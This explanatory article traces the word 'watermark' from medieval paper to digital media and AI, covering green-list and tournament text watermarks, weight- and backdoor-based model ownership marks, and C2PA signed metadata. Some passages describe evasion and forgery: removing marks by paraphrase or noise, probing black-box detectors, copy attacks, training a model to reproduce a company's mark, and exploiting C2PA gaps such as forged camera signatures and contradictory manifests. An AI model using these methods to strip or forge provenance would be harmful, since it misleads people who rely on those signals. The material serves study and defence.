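# What "watermarking" means in AI: the history of the word and its different senses

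## Where the word "watermark" comes from and how it reached AI

The word "watermark" originally meant a design that a papermaker forms in a sheet while making it and that shows when someone holds the sheet up to the light. Since about 1990 engineers have also used the word for a hidden signal in a digital image, recording or video. In artificial intelligence (AI) it has several more meanings. An output watermark is a signal that a developer places in generated text, images, audio or video so that an algorithm can detect it later. A model watermark is placed in an AI model's numerical weights or trained behaviour, usually to show who owns the model. People also use the word for visible watermarks, which are logos or notices on the content, and sometimes for signed metadata, which is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from.

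Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act obliges AI providers to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format". It takes effect in August 2026, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026). A news report that month that AI companies must now "watermark" their output could therefore refer to a hidden signal, a signed record or both.

### Paper marks

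To make a watermark, a papermaker adds a pattern of thin wire to the mould. The paper comes out slightly thinner over the wire, so more light passes through. The oldest watermarked paper found in archives dates from 1292 and comes from Fabriano in Italy, according to Hartung and Kutter's survey *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* (1999). About 40 mills competed there, selling coarse sheets that artisans smoothed and merchants resold, so buyers had trouble telling whose paper they were getting and how good it was. The mark identified the mill. Cox, Miller, Bloom and colleagues (2008), in the textbook *Digital Watermarking and Steganography*, date the first marks to about 1282 and are less sure of their purpose. The marks may have identified the mould or the maker, or they may have been mystical signs or decoration.

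By the eighteenth century, papermakers in Europe and America were using watermarks as trademarks and to record dates and sheet sizes. Issuers of money had also begun using them to guard against counterfeiting. The English word "watermark" dates from around the same time. It is somewhat misleading, since water plays no special part in making the mark.

In 1779 the *Gentleman's Magazine* reported that John Mathison had found a way to counterfeit the watermark in banknote paper and had offered to reveal it in exchange for a pardon. The bank refused, and he was hanged. Watermarks later served as evidence in court. Hartung and Kutter describe a French case from 1887 in which watermarks proved that two letters had been backdated, which led to President Grévy's resignation.

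### Electronic marks and the quarrel over the name

In 1954 Emil Hembrooke of the Muzak Corporation, which supplied background music to businesses, filed a patent for marking recordings. His equipment intermittently removed a narrow band of sound around 1 kHz, and the lengths of the gaps spelled out a Morse code that identified the recording. Hembrooke wanted to prevent piracy, and he compared the result to a watermark in paper. Muzak used the system until about 1984. *The first 50 years of electronic watermarking* (Cox and Miller, 2002) therefore starts its history in 1954.

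Accounts differ on who first wrote "digital watermark" and when. Hartung and Kutter credit Andrew Tirkel and colleagues with coining "water mark", as two words, around 1993. Another common account credits Tirkel and Charles Osborne with coining the term in December 1992. The spelling was still unsettled in 1994, when *A digital watermark* (Van Schyndel, Tirkel and Osborne) used one word in its title and both spellings in its abstract.

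According to the textbook *Digital Watermarking and Steganography*, two researchers in Japan, N. Komatsu and H. Tominaga, "appear to have first used" the term in 1988. The title of their 1988 paper mentions only a "concealed image", but their May 1990 paper, *A proposal on digital watermark in document image communication*, uses the term in its title and defines it as a way of embedding secret information in a document image. That was before December 1992, so Tirkel and Osborne were not the first to use the name, though they may well have arrived at it independently, as Hartung and Kutter believe happened with the idea itself.

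Komatsu and Tominaga presented their watermark as a new kind of signature, meant to authenticate a document and its provider. Within a few years most of the field had turned to copyright. The Mosaic web browser appeared in November 1993, and record labels and film studios could see that digital songs and films can be copied without loss of quality. Encryption offered limited help, because a paying customer has to decrypt a file to play it and can then pass it on. A mark inside the content would remain after decryption. The INSPEC index of technical literature listed 2 publications on digital watermarking for 1992 and 103 for 1998.

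### How a spread-spectrum watermark works

*Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) describes a way to make such a mark invisible but still hard to remove. The term "spread spectrum" comes from radio, where engineers spread a narrow signal over a wide band of frequencies so that it is very faint at any one of them. A receiver given the locations of the faint pieces can add them back together.

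The first step is to convert the image into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, a standard operation that rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine grain. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. Cox and colleagues set aside the coefficient for average brightness and take the largest of the others, for instance the top 1,000. These carry much of what a viewer sees, which makes them a surprising place to hide a mark. Several earlier designers had put their marks in the least significant bits of the data, where nobody would notice a change, but compression software removes such marks along with the other detail that nobody notices.

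The owner then draws 1,000 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call this sequence x. Each chosen coefficient v becomes

v′ = v(1 + αx)

where α is a small number that sets the strength of the mark. With α = 0.1, a coefficient of 500 paired with an x of 0.8 rises to 540, and one paired with an x of −1.2 falls to 440. Reversing the transform gives back a picture that looks the same as before. The sequence x is the secret key, the piece of information that the owner keeps private and that a detector needs in order to find the mark.

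To test a suspect copy, the owner converts it into frequencies too, compares its coefficients with those of the original, and solves the formula for x. The answer is a recovered sequence, x\*, which will be a damaged version of x if someone has edited the copy. The detector correlates the two:

score = (x · x\*) / √(x\* · x\*)

The dot means the detector multiplies the two sequences entry by entry and adds up the products. If the copy is undamaged, x\* equals x and the score is the square root of the sum of the squares of x. Each square averages 1, so the sum is about 1,000 and the score is about √1000, or 32. If x is unrelated to the image, positive and negative products largely cancel, so the score is near 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

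The gap between 0 and 32 leaves plenty of room for a threshold. Suppose the owner announces a match only when the score is above 6. A normally distributed score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 6 about once in a billion trials. This is the false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that a test wrongly flags. The figure holds only if the owner fixed x before seeing the suspect copy, because someone who studies an image first can compose a sequence to fit it and produce a high score at will.

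The same arithmetic gives a measure of robustness, meaning how well a mark survives ordinary editing or attempts to remove it. If editing adds random noise three times as strong as the mark to the recovered sequence, the expected score drops from √1000 to √1000/√10, which is 10 and still well above the threshold. To bring it down to 6, an attacker would need to add noise a little over five times as strong as the mark across all 1,000 coefficients. This would also degrade the picture, because those coefficients have the most effect on how it looks.

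Cox and colleagues had described practical tests in a patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, first filed in September 1995. They shrank a marked image to half its size and enlarged it again, which lost 75 percent of the data. They cut away all but the central quarter and filled in the rest from the unmarked original. They also printed the image, photocopied it and scanned it back in. The detector's response stayed above chance each time. When they put five different marks in one image, one after another, the detector found all five. Averaging five differently marked copies did not hide the marks either. The inventors ran these tests themselves and chose the attacks, so a real attacker might try more than they did.

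The method needs the original image for comparison, whereas Hartung and Kutter noted that most of the newer techniques of the late 1990s did not. They also warned that a mark is robust only while the ability to read it is restricted. Even with a public "black-box" detector, which shows only whether a mark is present and not how it works, an attacker can alter a file a little at a time until the detector no longer finds the mark.

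### What counted as a watermark in the 1990s

As more papers appeared, Hartung and Kutter complained that the terms were "often confused" and tried to separate them. They used "steganography" for secret communication in which the sender relies on outsiders not knowing that a message exists. Such messages usually do not survive editing, but a watermark has to, even when an attacker knows that it is there and how the method works, so long as the attacker lacks the key. They also distinguished watermarks from cryptographic signatures, which are meant to detect any alteration of a file, whereas designers usually want a watermark to survive alterations. Early papers had called watermarks "embedded signatures", a name close to what Komatsu and Tominaga had proposed in 1990, but Hartung and Kutter reported that it had mostly fallen out of use because it invited confusion with cryptographic signatures.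 They used "fingerprint" for a watermark unique to one recipient, a sense that another has since largely replaced.

They also ruled out visible watermarks. They wrote that a logo laid over a preview picture is "not" a watermark in the sense of their survey, although they admitted that it resembles the marks in paper very closely.

Other specialists defined the terms differently. The textbook defines a watermark as an imperceptible message about the thing that contains it. The subject of the message, rather than its survival, separates watermarking from steganography. One of the textbook's examples is an inaudible time code that radio stations hid in their broadcasts in the late 1940s. The code was not a watermark, because it gave the time of day and had nothing to do with the programme. Margaret Thatcher is said to have traced a leak by giving each minister a copy of a document with slightly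 different word spacing. By the same test, that spacing would be a watermark, because it identified the holder of the copy.

Well before anyone applied the word to AI, sources also disagreed about whether a watermark had to be invisible. Mintzer, Lotspiech and Morimoto (1997), in *Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users*, allowed for marks that are "barely perceptible", and Cox and colleagues' patent gives a visible seal over an image as a simple example of a watermark. Hartung and Kutter's definition centred on robustness, but their list of applications included "fragile" watermarks, which break when someone alters the file and so reveal the tampering. Honsinger (2002), in *Digital Watermarking*, found confusion among users, policy makers and researchers, and complained of "multiple meanings for technical terms".

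### From media files to AI

Text was still hard to watermark. Engineers could mark a page by shifting its lines or word spaces a fraction of a millimetre, but the mark was in the image of the page, so retyping the words removed it. Cox and colleagues expressly excluded plain text files from their patent. A sentence has only its words to alter, far fewer than the millions of values in a photograph that can change slightly without anyone noticing. Susser and colleagues explain that older techniques for text substituted synonyms after the writing was finished, which can change the meaning.

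A system that writes the text itself has more freedom, because it often has several acceptable ways to continue. In 2011 Ashish Venugopal and colleagues at Google proposed watermarking machine translations by choosing among translations of similar quality. They wanted developers to be able to recognise machine-translated text and leave it out of training data, because translation systems learned from text collected on the web, and more and more of that text was itself machine-translated.

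In 2017 Yusuke Uchida and colleagues applied the word "watermark" to neural networks. They embedded a mark in a network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that its developer could show ownership if somebody copied it. Songs had posed the same copyright problem in the 1990s.

The sense that now dominates the news came with chatbots. In a November 2022 lecture, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a scheme for marking the text that the company's language models produce. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published another method in January 2023. By December of that year there were enough competing schemes that *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for comparing them.

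Like the 1997 detector, the detectors for these text marks look for a faint pattern spread over many places and calculate how likely it would be to appear by chance. Susser and colleagues describe the result as a p-value, the probability of seeing such evidence in unmarked content. A score of 6 in the example above has a p-value of about one in a billion.

### Whether AI reverses the purpose

Susser and colleagues argue that AI has reversed the purpose of watermarks, because a traditional watermark showed that a thing was authentic and a watermark on generated content shows that it is not. They conclude that a traditional watermark should be difficult to forge, while an AI watermark should be difficult to remove.

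The contrast works well for paper. Mathison wanted to put a mark where it did not belong, and a counterfeiter gains nothing by removing the watermark from a genuine banknote. The contrast fits the digital marks of the 1990s badly, because a pirate with a marked film wants to remove the mark. Resistance to removal was a central requirement in the copyright literature. Hartung and Kutter required a watermark to stay in the data through "all hostile attacks", and Cox and colleagues wanted removal to be virtually impossible without ruining the material. Designers of AI watermarks inherited this requirement from copyright protection.

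Forgery also remained a concern. The same patent requires that people who pool their marked copies be unable to produce a new valid mark, and by 2000 researchers had published a "copy attack", which copies a watermark from one image into another. AI watermarks have a similar problem, because anyone able to add one to a genuine photograph could pass the photograph off as machine-made.

The claim about purpose is better supported, although the change predates the current wave of AI. Venugopal and colleagues already wanted to identify machine-made text in 2011. The change also affects what a missing mark means. A banknote without its watermark is suspect because every genuine note has one. Text or an image without an AI watermark may be a person's work, or it may have come from a model whose provider does not use watermarks, or have lost its mark in editing.

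## Is the mark in the output or in the model?

An AI watermark can be in a model's output or in the model itself, and the wording of a claim often leaves unclear which is meant. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a mark in text, though its title could suggest a mark in the model. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses "watermarked model" to mean a model whose responses carry a mark.

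The test for a watermark usually shows whether it is in the output or in the model. To look for an output watermark, someone runs a detector on a passage, picture or recording, as a teacher might with a suspicious essay. The company that provides the model normally holds the key, and a match is evidence that its system helped make the content. To look for a model watermark, someone reads the weights of a suspected copy of a model or sends it inputs. A company might do this if it thinks a rival is selling a copy of its model. The owner of the original holds the key, and a match is evidence that the suspect model derives from the original. If a text does not describe the test, words such as "ownership" and "theft" point to a model watermark, and "AI-generated" points to an output watermark.

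### Green words and red words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 or more. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues add a step before the conversion. The software hashes the preceding token and a secret key together to get a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

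With δ = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token relative to a red one by e², or about 7.4. If two tokens were equally likely and only one is green, the green one now has an 88 percent chance. A red token that had a 99.9 percent chance still has a 99.3 percent chance, even when every alternative is green. The rule changes the probabilities a lot where the model has several good options and very little where it has one. A simpler version in the same paper bans red tokens outright, which would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

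The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

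z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 5.7. Roughly one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high.

If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is again 70 percent, but the expected number is 10, the standard deviation is about 2.2, and z is only about 1.8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give 14 or more heads about 6 percent of the time, so a teacher who checked 100 unmarked sentences of this length would expect about six to be at least this green.

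Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z threshold of 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length in tokens, T. At 70 percent green, z equals 0.4√T and reaches 4 at 100 tokens, while at 55 percent it equals 0.1√T and takes 1,600 tokens to get there. They tested the method on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. It mostly missed passages in which the model had few options, typically because it was repeating memorised text.

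The false positive rate is calculated as if each token were an independent trial, but repeated word pairs are not independent. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each repeated pair only once.

They also calculated how much editing the mark can withstand. In a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each token also determines the list for the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of about 6.3. An attacker who does not know the lists would turn only about 200 red with the same number of changes.

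### Changing only the source of randomness

Unlike adding δ, Scott Aaronson's proposal of November 2022 doesn't change the model's probabilities. The software already uses random numbers to pick each token, and in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson suggested computing those numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. The choices look as random as before to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recompute the numbers and check whether the choices follow them. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype that needed only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson conceded that paraphrasing the text with another AI would defeat the method. According to his *Theory and AI Alignment*, OpenAI never deployed it, partly because the company feared losing customers to a competitor.

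Google deployed a method of this family, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues describe it as a knockout tournament between tokens. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities (eight for a three-round tournament, for example) and pairs them off. The key and the previous four tokens determine each candidate's score, 0 or 1, in each round. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the scores for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

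A tournament with one round and two possible words shows why the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the model gives "grey" the probability p and "overcast" the probability 1 − p. Both candidates are "grey" with probability p², in which case "grey" wins. The candidates differ with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case "grey" wins half the time, averaged over the scores that the key might produce. The total probability that "grey" wins is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p, which is the probability the model gave it.

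The winner's average score, however, is 0.5 + p(1 − p)/2. That is 0.625 when the two words are equally likely, 0.505 when one of them has a 99 percent chance, and exactly 0.5 when one is certain, which leaves no signal to detect.

The result depends on each match having two competitors, a setting that Dathathri and colleagues call "non-distortionary". Larger matches make the mark stronger but change the probabilities. Even the non-distortionary setting makes a model's responses somewhat less varied. The team compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found that the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, well within the range expected by chance. Such ratings are crude, but people who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either.

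Methods in this family mark text as software picks each token, so the model's weights stay the same and the mark depends on the settings. Anthropic's Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models may not reliably produce marked text if a user changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. The same model can therefore produce marked text for one user and unmarked text for another.

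### Exact answers, code and proofreading

All these methods depend on choices that could have been made differently. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which the next word has to be "Mathematica". The answer to "2 + 2 =" is also fixed. Much of a computer program has to be exact too, though its comments can be worded in many ways. Susser and colleagues likewise expect a weaker mark in code than in stories from the same system.

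Light proofreading leaves little trace because nearly all the words are still the writer's own. Suppose a person writes 1,000 tokens, a model that uses green lists corrects 20 of them, and 16 of the corrections are green. About 490 of the other 980 tokens will be green by chance, which makes 506 in total. That is only 6 more than the 500 expected by chance, and gives a z-score of about 0.4. But when a model translates a person's own essay, it chooses every word, so the translation can test positive. Anthropic therefore describes a match as a sign that Claude was likely involved, and says that a match can't distinguish writing from heavy editing.

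### Testing without the key

Outsiders usually lack the key, so Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to tell from Claude's answers alone whether its text carries a mark. In a published test, the model copies a phrase and then chooses one of four words. If the text carries a mark, the model's preference among the four should shift with the phrase. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a mark in Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic says is marked.

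Desyatirikov found one possible reason by experimenting on a small open model. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the words just before it have appeared earlier. If the software also counts words in the prompt, copying a phrase from the prompt turns off the mark in the text that the test checks. It is not known whether Claude works this way.

A redesigned test found a shift on Fable but none on two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some phrases than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of the same size. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. When an outsider's test doesn't find a mark,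 that is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Marks in images

Image generators can add the mark after the picture is finished. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) uses one neural network, the encoder, to change the picture slightly and another, the decoder, to look for those changes. The developers train the decoder to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after compression, cropping and similar edits, while limiting how much the encoder may alter a picture. Unlike the spread-spectrum method of 1997, this method does not need the original picture for comparison. The decoder can also read a payload, a short string of bits that can, for example, distinguish one user's pictures from another's.

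By 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames in this way. Black-and-white pictures and logos with few colours are harder to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues call their method "post-hoc" because it adds the mark after generation. A post-hoc detector, by contrast, is a tool for judging content that nobody has marked.

### Marks that identify a model

Viewers see every pixel of a picture, but nobody looks at a model's weights for their own sake. A mark can alter them freely as long as the model still does its job. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, used this freedom to write a 256-bit message into a network that recognises images. The owner chooses the message and a secret table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies the weights w of one layer by the numbers in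 row j and adds up the products:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

(Here w is an average over the layer's filters, the small pattern detectors that make it up.) Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a cost, E₀, which measures the network's mistakes. Uchida and colleagues added a second term:

E = E₀ + λE_R

E_R is high when the sums have the wrong signs for the message, and λ sets how strongly training penalises this. Training finds weights that both recognise pictures and encode the message, which is possible because the network has far more weights than it needs. The network's error rate was 7.97 percent with the mark and 8.04 percent without it. Writing the message into an already trained network worked much worse. The gentlest of the settings tested that stored every bit raised the error rate to 10.57 percent.

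In a dispute, the owner has to obtain the suspect model's weights. An unrelated network would match about half the bits by chance, so 256 correct bits would be overwhelming evidence of copying. As with the image marks of the 1990s, this is true only if the owner fixed the key and the message beforehand.

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues put the mark in the model's behaviour instead. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label, such as "automobile", and included them in the training. Security researchers call such a planted response a backdoor and normally regard it as a weakness. The marked networks gave the planted answer for all 100 pictures. Unmarked networks did so 7 percent of the time with ten possible labels and 1 percent with 100, close to guessing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

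The owner can run this test through a rival's public service, without seeing the weights. But an impostor could also show odd pictures to somebody else's model, record its answers and claim to have planted them. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, which is a sealed record of the pictures and labels that the owner can open later but cannot change. Opening it reveals the pictures, and whoever has the copied model can then train it to stop giving the planted answers, so the simplest version suits a single hearing before a judge.

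Either test can show that one model derives from another, but not whether the copying broke a licence. Neither can show that an ordinary essay is AI-made, because Uchida's test examines a model's weights and Adi's examines a model's answers to secret inputs. Dathathri and colleagues note the same limit for language models trained on secret trigger phrases, because these models produce the mark only in response to those phrases.

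### Whether model watermarks survive further training

Someone who copies a model can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, and this may damage the mark. In Uchida and colleagues' tests, all 256 bits survived both fine-tuning and setting the smallest 65 percent of the layer's weights to zero. Writing a second watermark over the first did more harm, corrupting 30.9 percent of the bits in the smallest layer they tried and 0.4 percent in the largest. Adi and colleagues found that marks present from the start of training held up well under four kinds of fine-tuning, while marks added to a finished network sometimes weakened badly.

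According to *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning and compression often erase conventional marks in weights. The mark it proposes remained readable after fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and distillation (training another model to imitate the first). *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses secret triggers to mark models that control robots. Confidence in identifying the marked model stayed close to 100 percent during retraining on a different set of tasks.

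In both cases the inventors tested their own design, as Uchida and colleagues had in 2017, so "survives fine-tuning" is best read as "survives the fine-tuning that the inventors tried". *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) points out that trigger tests also become unreliable if the triggers leak. An owner cannot add a mark to a model that has already leaked, which *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) gives as a reason to identify models by their existing behaviour.

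### Open-weight models that mark their own text

Some developers publish their models' weights, so users can run the models with their own software and leave out the step that marks the text. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the model to produce marked text by itself. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a "student" model learned to imitate a "teacher" whose software added a watermark. The student could then generate text with a highly detectable watermark without any special software, but it lost this ability after fine-tuning on normal text.

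This mark is in the model's weights, but it is still an output watermark, because the tester examines a text to find out whether a model wrote it. Since the mark is in the weights, modifying the model can damage it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists four common modifications that such a mark has to survive: quantization, fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

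In tests so far, how well a mark survives has depended on how the model was modified. Using Llama-2-7B, *OpenStamp* (2026) found that further training on web text weakened every mark it compared, including its own, while quantization did little damage. Training a model to follow instructions can leave the mark strong in general text but weak in answers to instructions, which are what most users ask for. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a mark that survived every kind of merging tested. Text from a downloaded model may show no mark because somebody fine-tuned the model first.

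### Models trained on marked text

A model can also pick up an output watermark that nobody meant to give it. If its training data includes watermarked text, it learns a slight preference for the same green words in the same contexts. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this "radioactivity". Someone with the original key can give the suspect model a text, count how often the next token it predicts is green, and calculate how likely that count would be by chance. In experiments reported in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the p-value was below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that the trace is easier to detect when the watermark is stronger or when watermarked text makes up more of the training data, and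 that detection also depends on the model's size and the training method.

This test examines a model using the key of an output watermark. A match is evidence that the suspect model's developers trained it on text from the marked system, perhaps without knowing where the text came from. It does not mean that anyone copied weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that an attacker could deliberately train a model to reproduce a company's watermark and then use that model to generate damaging text. The company's detector would report a match even though the company's own model did not generate the text.

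## Is there a mark in the content at all?

When Claude writes text, Anthropic's software places a watermark in the choice of words. When Claude makes a picture file, the software attaches a signed note to the file without changing the picture itself. Anthropic describes this note as "very different from a watermark", though a news report might call both watermarks.

People also trace AI content with post-hoc detectors, which analyse its style, and with databases of fingerprints. Neither method needs a hidden signal. The wording of a claim often shows which method is meant. "Credentials" and "manifest" point to signed metadata. A tool advertised as recognising text from any AI model is a post-hoc detector, because a watermark test needs a particular provider's key.

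### One image through C2PA

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The public name for the technology is Content Credentials. Both camera makers and AI companies use it, so a credential on a picture does not by itself mean that AI made the picture.

Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. The software first writes statements about it, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls "assertions". One assertion might name the program that created the picture and give the source type as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means AI output.

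Next, the software computes a hash of the file. This is a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, that changes completely if anything in the file changes. The record will sit inside the file, so the calculation skips the bytes reserved for it. The software adds the hash to the record, which ties the record to this one file. C2PA calls this a "hard binding".

The software then signs the record with a private key that only the signer should have, and puts the signed record, called a manifest, into the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes with a certificate identifying the private key's holder.

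When someone opens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program checks the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it still matches. If all three checks pass, it displays the statements. The program needs no secret key, so anyone can check a credential, whereas the provider usually controls who can test for an output watermark.

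The check fails if someone changes a single pixel or saves the picture again at slightly lower quality, because the new hash no longer matches the old one. The mismatch does not show whether the change was important. An editing program that supports C2PA can continue the history by writing a new manifest with a new hash and keeping the old manifest.

A social media platform may discard the manifest when it processes an uploaded picture. Anyone who then downloads the picture gets a file with no credential, which looks the same as a file that never had one. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident in this way and is trivial to remove on purpose. In its FAQ, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

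Since December 2025 the specification has also covered plain text files, in which software stores the manifest as a string of invisible characters. The words themselves carry no signal, so retyping them produces a copy without the manifest, although someone could easily mistake the invisible characters for a text watermark.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements and that the file and the record still match. It does not show that the statements are true, as C2PA itself explains. Under the specification, the signer is responsible only for statements it makes itself, not for those its software gathered, for example from a person typing into a form.

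A camera can also sign a picture it did not take. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect privacy.

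Golaszewski and colleagues found other gaps. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location out of the hash, so they could change the location without breaking the match. They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the tools did not detect the change. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. According to the specification, a record without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

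Golaszewski and colleagues found the underlying cryptography sound, but they found weaknesses in how the specification uses it and how companies implement it. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Young, Vaughan and colleagues are more favourable in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report they wrote for Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA. But they agree that the value of a signature depends on where the signing takes place. In a data centre, the company running the service controls both the software and the key, whereas the owner of a personal computer can alter the signing program and make it sign false statements.

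### Reconnecting a file with its record

C2PA addresses lost metadata with a "soft binding", which combines signed metadata with a watermark or a fingerprint. In the watermark version, the provider keeps a copy of the metadata in an online database and hides a reference number in the picture. If a platform discards the attached metadata, a checking tool can read the number from the pixels and look up the copy.

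This watermark may only point to a record of how a picture was made. A news agency could use one to reconnect a genuine photograph with a record of who took it, so finding the mark does not mean that AI made the picture.

The recovered record still contains the original hash. If the platform removed only the metadata, the hash can still match, and the record is as useful as before. If the platform also compressed the picture, the hash will not match, so the record shows where the picture probably came from, but the tool cannot confirm that nobody has altered it.

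Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a tool could get from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence. In each of these, the tool found either a valid manifest attached to the file or a watermark leading to a stored manifest, and the hash matched. They suggest showing the public only these results and leaving weaker matches to investigators, who can look for other evidence.

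### When the record and the watermark disagree

Checking a manifest and looking for a watermark are separate procedures, and a file can pass both even when the manifest and watermark contain conflicting information about it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately made such files in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and added a 256-bit watermark using Meta's Pixel Seal.

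They then signed the same pictures in two ways. In one manifest, they named Stable Diffusion as the creator and gave the source as AI. In the other, they recorded only an edit by a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left the source out. The specification allows this because it does not require signers to declare that AI made a picture. The public Content Credentials checking tool correctly labelled a picture with the first manifest as AI-generated. It presented the same picture with the second manifest as edited by a person, without mentioning AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. A certificate from a trusted issuer would have removed that warning.

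Both checks had worked correctly. The manifest recorded what the signer chose to declare, and the watermark recorded that the picture had come from an AI system.

Nemecek and colleagues propose reading both signals and flagging any picture that has an AI watermark but whose valid manifest contains no reference to AI. In their tests this sorted all 3,500 files correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. At least 90 percent of the watermark's bits were still readable in each of those 1,500 files, and detection required only 75 percent. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because comparing two readable signals is simple and the researchers knew which watermark to look for. Someone checking an unfamiliar picture might need access to several companies' detectors. A weaker watermark might also not survive editing,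 which would leave the misleading manifest as the only evidence.

A genuine photograph can also be passed off as AI-made. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a real photograph. The tool adds a watermark and an accurate manifest. A website that reads only the watermark may then label the whole photograph as AI-made, while one that reads the manifest could show the original and mark the area that changed.

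AI-generated content often has no mark to compare. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used C2PA-style labels.

### What post-hoc detectors measure

A post-hoc detector looks for ordinary features that are more common in AI output than in human work. One example, given by Anthropic, is AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". Commercial detectors use trained models that detect many such features at once. Pangram, for instance, splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates into a label.

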